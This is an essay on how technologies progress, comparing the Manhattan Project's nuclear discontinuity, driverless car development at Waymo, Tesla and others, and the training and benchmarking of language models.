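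The scientists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of nuclear material into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for this to work. They switched to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and spent months testing it with other metals instead of plutonium. These tests were iterations on one part of the bomb. The Trinity explosion in July 1945 was the first test of the complete device.

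The uranium and plutonium routes change the arithmetic of the five-part machine described earlier. Each route needed both its material and its method, but the project needed only one route to succeed:

T = min(max(uranium, gun), max(plutonium, implosion))

where each word stands for the date when that part is ready. If each route independently has a 60% chance of succeeding by a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Paying for alternatives made an early date more likely, whereas every extra necessary part makes it less likely. In the event, both routes succeeded within weeks of each other.

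### Reworking the bomb

The iterative model fits much better after 1945. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 4,500 times its own weight. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts that ratio at 5 million by 1960, which means it doubled about every year and a half.

Bombs also became smaller. In 1953 the US Army fired an artillery shell with a yield of 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT), about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, did begin with an impractical version. The device the United States exploded in November 1952 yielded about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), but it weighed more than 70 tons and needed refrigeration equipment. Sixteen months later, a far lighter device released 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers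 had predicted.

That error shows how much weapon-makers still had to learn by testing. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich also describe major surprises that Cold War tests revealed about the effects of nuclear explosions. *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (Olson, 2026) reports that governments eventually tested more than 2,000 weapons. They held 178 tests in 1962 alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union hurried to check designs before an expected test ban.

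### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts studied how often technologies make sudden jumps, as background for forecasting AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and social media, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. *Discover* reported that the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Where the researchers could find data, they chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and judged by eye whether past progress had been linear or exponential.

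They then asked how many years the old trend would have needed to match the new result, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now jumps to 800. The discontinuity is

(800 − 600)/2 − 5 = 95 years

For an exponential trend, the researchers count doublings instead. Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years on these rounded figures. AI Impacts, using more exact data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

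The number of years depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line through the same rounded figures gives about three million years. AI Impacts says only that its alternative calculations gave more than three thousand. The bomb is far outside the old trend by any of these calculations, but the number of years reflects both the bomb's power and how slowly explosives had improved before it.

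AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were jumps of at least a hundred. Many came from sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point might look surprising. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was also a clear break from the earlier trend:

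| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
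| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The figures could also be too low, since the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, contained no jump of even ten years.

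The method also cannot count a capability with no predecessor as a jump, because the researchers needed at least two earlier data points to calculate a trend. For the same reason, an experience curve cannot give a cost before the first unit exists.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, forecasters could treat a jump as a possible sign that further progress will be faster too.

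### What to measure

The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. A ship took more than a week, so the cable was far faster for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Whether the cable counts as a 2,000-year jump or as no progress at all therefore depends on the length of the message.

Measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size, jumped most often. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a usable product averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A designer can often push one feature very far by sacrificing the rest. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years because too few customers needed a ship that large.

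The first nuclear weapons were no clear advance over conventional explosives in energy per dollar. Energy per weight matters because a plane has to carry the bomb, but AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that cost may be the better measure if the aim is to blow things up cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that an extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself. Spreading the Manhattan Project's whole cost over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000.

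These estimates are very rough. The bomb's price comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot, just before take-off, what his bomb had cost. The TNT figure counts only the explosive, so it understates the cost of a conventional bomb.

Energy per dollar also leaves out much of the bomb's military importance, because one aircraft could now do the work of a whole bombing campaign. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares cost per death instead. He estimates that the wartime atomic bombs were roughly competitive with firebombing, even including the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred.

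Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive. The United States had a lead of just over four years, which ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. Readers of his post disagreed about whether the United States could have used that lead to dominate the Soviet Union. Several pointed out that the early stockpile was small and that American bombers were easy targets for new jet fighters. By mid-1946 the country had built nine bombs and exploded five, leaving four. Although explosive power jumped in a single day, military power grew over several years as factories produced more bombs.

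### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa noticed four patterns while working on the AI Impacts study. The best known is that the first version of a technology is almost always terrible. The first Atlantic cable failed after about three weeks. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the shortest reasonable route across the Atlantic in 1919 and crash-landed in Ireland. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The Wright Flyer, whose longest flight lasted 59 seconds, would also fit this pattern.

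The cable and the 1919 flight are also among the ten events that AI Impacts judged to be both large jumps and clear breaks from the earlier trend. An inventor trying to reach a milestone improves whatever the milestone requires and neglects everything else, so a record-breaking machine can easily be useless. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 partly because his rivals were attempting more practical designs that were much harder to get right. Korzekwa calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows of, since it broke the record and worked as a weapon at the same time.

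He also finds that technologies tend to improve faster after a major advance. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the laser was invented, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. Computer chips are a counterexample, because their progress stayed remarkably smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

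Lesser-known advances often come shortly before the famous one. Researchers had made intense flashes of light by the early 1940s by setting off explosives in argon gas, so the laser did not follow a period of stagnation. Even the atomic bomb came a few years after a notable improvement in conventional explosives. Korzekwa considers this pattern weaker and suggests it may just reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000.

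His remaining pattern is that experts disagree until the advance happens, sometimes about basic facts. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and this eventually led to the cable's failure. Before Trinity, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, with guesses ranging from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT. They generally knew what they were unsure about, though, and disagreed about how well the bomb would work rather than what would make it explode.

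Korzekwa warns that he has not tested these patterns rigorously, and he puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%. Most of his examples are technologies that people had already suggested as sudden jumps, so they are not independent evidence for the AI Impacts study. It is also hard to say what counts as a first version. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was useful for pumping out mines, but it seems like a first version only if one ignores the less successful steam pumps before it.

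### A rare exception or a warning?

Christiano thinks the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, and there is a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI, and AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is also not convinced that a large jump in AI is likely.

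Grace also warns against confusing the chain reaction with the history of the technology. Some writers compare an AI that starts improving itself to a pile that suddenly becomes critical when a little uranium is added. But most of the jump in explosive power came from the size of the energy gap, so it is not evidence that an AI would improve itself explosively. Fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before Trinity. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually throughout that time, explosives would have advanced as much each year as they had in about a thousand years of past progress.

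Korzekwa agrees that the bomb was unusual but still takes it as a warning that if a government spent billions of dollars on a new AI capability, the first version might already be dangerous or give its owner a large strategic advantage. His strongest evidence is the contrast with the laser, which also used a new physical principle and soon far outperformed older lights, but was feeble at first. Maiman could build a small, poor laser cheaply and leave the improvements for later. On this view, a powerful first version is more likely in any field where each attempt is expensive and a rival may get there first.

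In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that powerful technologies have weaker predecessors but denied that these must give useful warning (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said that before the Chicago pile sustained a reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but only an hour earlier. Anyone looking back can find a predecessor of this kind, so its existence is weak evidence about whether the world had time to react.

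This is a good argument against relying on predecessors for warning, but the Chicago pile is an awkward example. Trinity came 31 months after the pile, because the project still had to make the plutonium and work out how to use it. People inside the project had plenty of warning, while the public had almost none because the project was secret.

Extending the trend in explosives could not have predicted the jump either, since their energy per weight had risen by only about 20% in the previous century. Physics was a better guide. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for a typical chemical reaction between atoms. Their calculation showed how large the jump could be but not when it would happen. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, recalled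 that in 1939 Niels Bohr had thought a bomb impossible unless the United States turned itself into one huge factory. Bohr correctly identified the hardest missing part but underestimated how much a government at war would pay for it.

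## Driverless cars: two routes tried at once

The Manhattan Project funded two routes to a bomb because nobody knew which would work. Competing companies have also tried two routes to a driverless car. Tesla has sold cars that do part of the driving and has kept adding functions, hoping the cars will eventually need no driver. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, aimed to remove the driver early in one small area, then rework the system and widen the area. Tesla's route looks like the incremental model and Waymo's like the iterative one, although the two routes now overlap a good deal.

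### Six levels that look like a staircase

Engineers usually describe a car's automation with six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. SAE has published the levels since 2014, according to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation*.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
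| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the whole time |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and can stop safely alone | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation describe how the car and the person divide the work, not how well the car drives, so a firm selling Level 2 cars is not necessarily two steps from Level 4. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore gives the car the whole task rather than one extra function. A shuttle that drives itself along one quiet street is at Level 4, while a car that can drive on most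 American roads with a driver supervising is at Level 2. SAE wrote in 2014 that the levels implied no particular order of market introduction.

### Jumping and flying

Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's driverless car project, argued against the conventional view that firms would gradually improve driver assistance until it became self-driving in his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (Urmson, 2015). According to digitalcast's transcript, he compared this view to believing that enough practice at jumping would eventually let him fly.

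His first reason was that people stop paying attention. In 2013 Google lent an early system to 100 employees from outside the project and told them to keep watching the road. One of them, travelling at 65 miles an hour on a freeway, turned round to find his laptop to charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology gets better. Professional drivers lose attention too. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

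He also argued that the two products need very different error rates. A braking aid that prevents only some crashes is still worth having, because the driver handles everything else. A driverless car makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, and Urmson put human crashes at about one per 100,000 miles. To match that, the car can make only one crash-causing mistake in

1,000 × 100,000 = 10⁸ decisions

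His third reason was that a driverless car has to cope with whatever it encounters. Google's cars had met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck round the road. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) summed up the task as handling "both the expected and the rare".

Supporters of the other route reply that a large fleet of customers' cars pays for the research and encounters far more of these rare events. Tesla's customers have driven more than 16 billion kilometres with its assistance system, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). That is about 37 times the distance that Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. If an event happens once in a million miles, Tesla's fleet would have encountered it about 10,000 times and Waymo's about 270.

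The reply has some merit, but those miles are less informative than they seem, because a customer who sees trouble coming takes over and nobody finds out what the car would have done. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* makes the related point that a car's performance with a safety driver does not necessarily predict its performance without one.

Tesla eventually got from driver assistance to driverless rides, so Urmson's analogy was too strong. But it got there partly by copying Waymo. It launched a taxi service in a limited part of Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars, and began removing the employees in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public.

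Tesla's software is also less incremental than its marketing suggests. Since 2020 some customers have had a version that attempts the whole drive through city streets and sometimes makes mistakes, so it counts as a crude version of the whole product under the test used earlier in this history. Tesla has reworked it repeatedly, and it now relies on a neural network trained on video of human driving. Waymo, meanwhile, has added freeways and new cities one at a time.

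### From the desert to the first driverless rides

The first well-known attempts at fully driverless driving were races run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best got stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The best distance had risen 18-fold in 19 months, although the courses differed. In November 2007, six vehicles finished a 60-mile race through a mock town with other traffic. Urmson was director of technology for the winning team.

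Google hired several of the racers. By late 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult routes of about 100 miles each without a person intervening. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2017 the project, by then called Waymo, began regular tests in the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides to the general public in a few of those suburbs in October 2020, about ten years after its cars had completed the 100-mile routes.

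### The Cruise accident

In August 2023 California let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

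Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and few engineers would have thought to test it with a person under the car. Cruise made things much worse by failing to tell regulators plainly that its car had dragged the person. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision, the company stopped all driverless operations, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

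By contrast, Pony.ai, a Chinese company, started trying to sell driver assistance to carmakers in 2023 but dropped the business in 2024, partly because its partners' models had not reached mass production, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). In 2024, its self-driving trucks brought in over five times as much revenue as its robotaxis, which gave the company income while the robotaxi business was still small.

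SpaceX could crash boosters into the sea at little risk to anyone, but driverless cars are tested among people who never agreed to the experiment, and one bad accident can end a company's testing. Firms therefore cannot shorten their development cycles simply by accepting more failures.

### Who was driving in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, as UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports. It had about 4,000 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but the cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

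Tesla had about 25 driverless cars in Texas in April 2026. By 17 November it had registered 1,507 for driverless use there, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. But a registered car may not be carrying anyone, and Waymo still drives far more driverless miles. Tesla reported 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between January and mid-October, while Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter. Tesla's taxis in California still have safety drivers.

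Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, is the largest Chinese operator. Baidu (2026) reported that the service had reached 30 cities by October and covered 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, though the distance is for "autonomous" driving and may include cars with safety drivers. Apollo Go runs without drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai but is still testing in London. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou. Huxiu puts the fleet of another Chinese firm, WeRide, at over 1,800 in July.

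Nobody inside a "driverless" car is driving, but people may still help it remotely. SAE distinguishes remote assistance, where a person advises the car, from remote driving. Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers. Tesla's remote operators can take control, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The amount of help affects the cost of a service and how much of the job the software does. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

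### How safe the cars are

The most independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

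Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles on city streets, up to June 2026 (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. Waymo raises the human figure because many minor crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

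Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and has worse safety equipment, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking. The objection is fair, but better equipment seems unlikely to explain a difference this large. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate, but it does not extend to freeways or to other companies.

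Tesla reports that its driverless taxis have injured nobody, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Its count includes only collisions in which the taxi made first contact. Tesla also reports that the taxis have hit no pedestrians or cyclists, but human drivers would have been expected to hit only 0.52 over that distance. Human drivers would therefore have had a chance of e^(−0.52), or about 59%, of hitting none, so this record is little evidence that the taxis are safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

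Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has claimed that Apollo Go is about ten times safer than human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). Pony.ai says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. This figure is more interesting because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, though premiums also depend on repair costs and on how much business an insurer wants.

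### Why rare events take so long

Suppose a car has ten faults that each show up once in 1,000 miles, ten that each show up once in 10,000 miles, and ten that each show up once in 100,000. Engineers fix each fault perfectly the first time they see it. At the start, the car fails about every 90 miles. The engineers need about 2,900 miles of driving, on average, to find all ten common faults, and the car then fails about every 900 miles. They need about 29,000 miles to find the next ten, and about 290,000 to find the last ten.

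Each tenfold improvement therefore takes about ten times as much driving as the one before. This is the same slowdown as in Muth's model of falling costs. A forecaster who watched the first few thousand miles would see the car improve quickly and could easily conclude it was nearly finished. If the fleet grows tenfold between improvements, each one can take the same calendar time, which is the best argument for putting many cars on the road.

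Demonstrations are nearly useless for judging the later stages. Understanding Robots notes that nobody should now expect a mistake in a typical ride, or even in 100 rides. Proving that a car is safe can take as much driving as making it safe. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate *r*, the chance of no deaths in *M* miles would be

P = e^(−rM)

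which falls below 5% at about 250 million miles. Even a perfect record would have to be that long before it showed that the car was less deadly than human drivers. Waymo has driven slightly further, but at least one of its cars has been in a fatal crash, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in 2025. It still has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

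Real fixes are also imperfect. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several had driven into freeway construction zones, and it suspended freeway rides while it worked on the problem. Its cars then drove into construction zones again. On 11 November California barred them from freeways as an imminent hazard, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states too. Over the previous year it had also dealt with cars that passed stopped school buses or drove into floodwater.

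Some rare events affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation at the same time, and some blocked the road while they waited. A small fleet would probably not have revealed that problem.

Simulation can produce some rare events often. Baidu's system generates up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. But simulation helps only with situations the simulator produces realistically. The rework seems to improve safety over time. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los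 Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | First public riders in 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
| March 2015 | Urmson: his team means to ensure that his 11-year-old son never needs a driving licence, four and a half years later | In late 2019, driverless rides only for a small group near Phoenix |
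| December 2015 | Elon Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's first driverless taxi rides in January 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a driverless taxi without a steering wheel in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022; General Motors quit in 2024 |
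| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | About 4,000 cars of all kinds and 71,000 paid rides a day in 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |

These are famous forecasts, mostly by people with something to sell, so they probably make informed opinion look more wrong than it was. The size of their errors also varies a lot. Brin expected five years, and the public waited eight for a ride without a driver. In 2015 Musk expected two years, and Tesla took ten.

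Some of the errors came from missing parts. In October 2016 Tesla said that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. It has since replaced the computer in new cars twice, and in January 2025 Musk admitted that cars with the 2019 computer would need another upgrade for owners who had bought the self-driving software. Investigators of the Uber crash found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. That part was also missing, but engineers could have added it quickly.

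Underestimating the number of cycles seems to have caused more of the delay. Google, Waymo and General Motors already had cars that could drive themselves most of the time when they made their forecasts. They expected the remaining faults to disappear about as fast as the earlier ones, but the faults in each new cycle were rarer and took more driving to find, and some came back after engineers thought they had fixed them. Ford's case is harder to classify, because Ford stopped funding the work before anyone could learn how many more cycles its cars needed.

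The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in specific cases. An engineer could describe floodwater recognition as a part that Waymo's cars lacked, or as one more weakness in a system that already recognised most hazards. A forecaster in 2012 could have listed "handling unusual situations" as a single missing part without any idea how long it would take.

In March 2016 Urmson gave a more careful forecast, saying that driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, depending on the place, because they would come first to areas with easy roads and good weather. The range is too wide to score, but it fits what happened better than any date in the table. Driverless taxis were available in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 but still aren't in most American towns.

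## Language models: retrained wholes and added parts

Tesla kept adding functions to cars that people were already driving, while Waymo reworked a complete driverless system. Companies that make language models have done both at once. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on one. Each new generation is the same kind of program, retrained as a whole with more computation and better methods. Companies have also added abilities that earlier models lacked, such as following instructions, running other programs and working through a problem before answering.

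### How companies train a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. These start out random, so the untrained model produces gibberish. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and the model gives a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the penalty is

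penalty = −ln p

The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 50% and 3.0 when *p* is 5%. The software calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the penalty, adjusts each one slightly to lower it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Researchers call the average penalty the *loss*.

This stage, *pretraining*, takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

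The model learns grammar, facts and arithmetic by reducing the same penalty, so developers don't program them in separately or finish them one by one. GPT-2, from 2019, could already write paragraphs, answer questions and translate, though mostly badly. Because it was a complete version that did the job poorly, it passes the test for the iterative model.

When a company pretrains a successor from scratch, it discards the old parameters and keeps the data, the software and what its engineers learned. Outsiders have trouble measuring this cycle. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then released six more numbered versions in the next 11 months. Companies seldom disclose which releases involved new pretraining and which were existing networks trained further.

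### What they added

GPT-3 often continued a question with more questions instead of answering it, because lists of questions are common on the web. Companies fixed this by training models further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's ratings of alternative answers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this further training changes how useful a model is without making pretraining more efficient.

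Companies train models to use tools by writing commands in an agreed format. An ordinary program runs each command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the result to the model's input. Agent software repeats this in a loop so the model can work through a long task. Companies have also lengthened the *context*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2 to a million for some later models.

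In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini. To train one, a company gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out its working at length, and rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. This training, a form of *reinforcement learning*, makes the model more likely to use the kinds of working that succeeded.

Agent software is the clearest addition because it is a separate program. Instruction training and reinforcement learning change the parameters set during pretraining, so an engineer could fairly call them rework of the whole, though a user would see a new ability. The added parts also depend on the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves a problem, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay on the site beren.io, argues that it started to work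 partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward.

### The Capabilities Index

Companies and researchers test models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models often have few in common. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines the results in its Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* uses to compare models over time. The method gives each model an ability *a* and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

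score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Overlapping benchmarks allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
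| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5, not a reasoning model | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. Its separate analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, splits the record by date and finds a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which weakens the 8-point figure. April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning cannot explain the whole change unless the estimated date is a little too early.

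Epoch's table contains two pairs of models that help isolate the effect of reasoning training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the pretrained network behind its V3 model. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen model. The version trained to reason scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0. Reasoning training thus added about six points in each case, or roughly a year of progress at the slower rate.

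But the best score rose by nearly 26 points between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, much more than one step of six points. Reasoning began as an added part, and companies then iterated on it by increasing and improving the reinforcement learning while they retrained the networks underneath.

The pace may have increased again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this to AI's help with research. However, METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot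 check much of it.

The evidence for a faster pace also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's finding, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a reading of one sudden jump in otherwise unchanged progress. Epoch's public scores are ambiguous too. The best score rose at about 13 points a year in the 13 months to October 2025 and at 18 points a year over the next eight months. No model then beat the record for nearly two months, and including that period lowers the second rate to about 15.

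### Time horizons

An index point does not correspond to any particular amount of work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a more tangible unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives each AI model six runs at the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

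P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, β (beta) is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that *h* is two hours and β is 1. The model then completes 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour ones, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be higher or lower than 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows the code.

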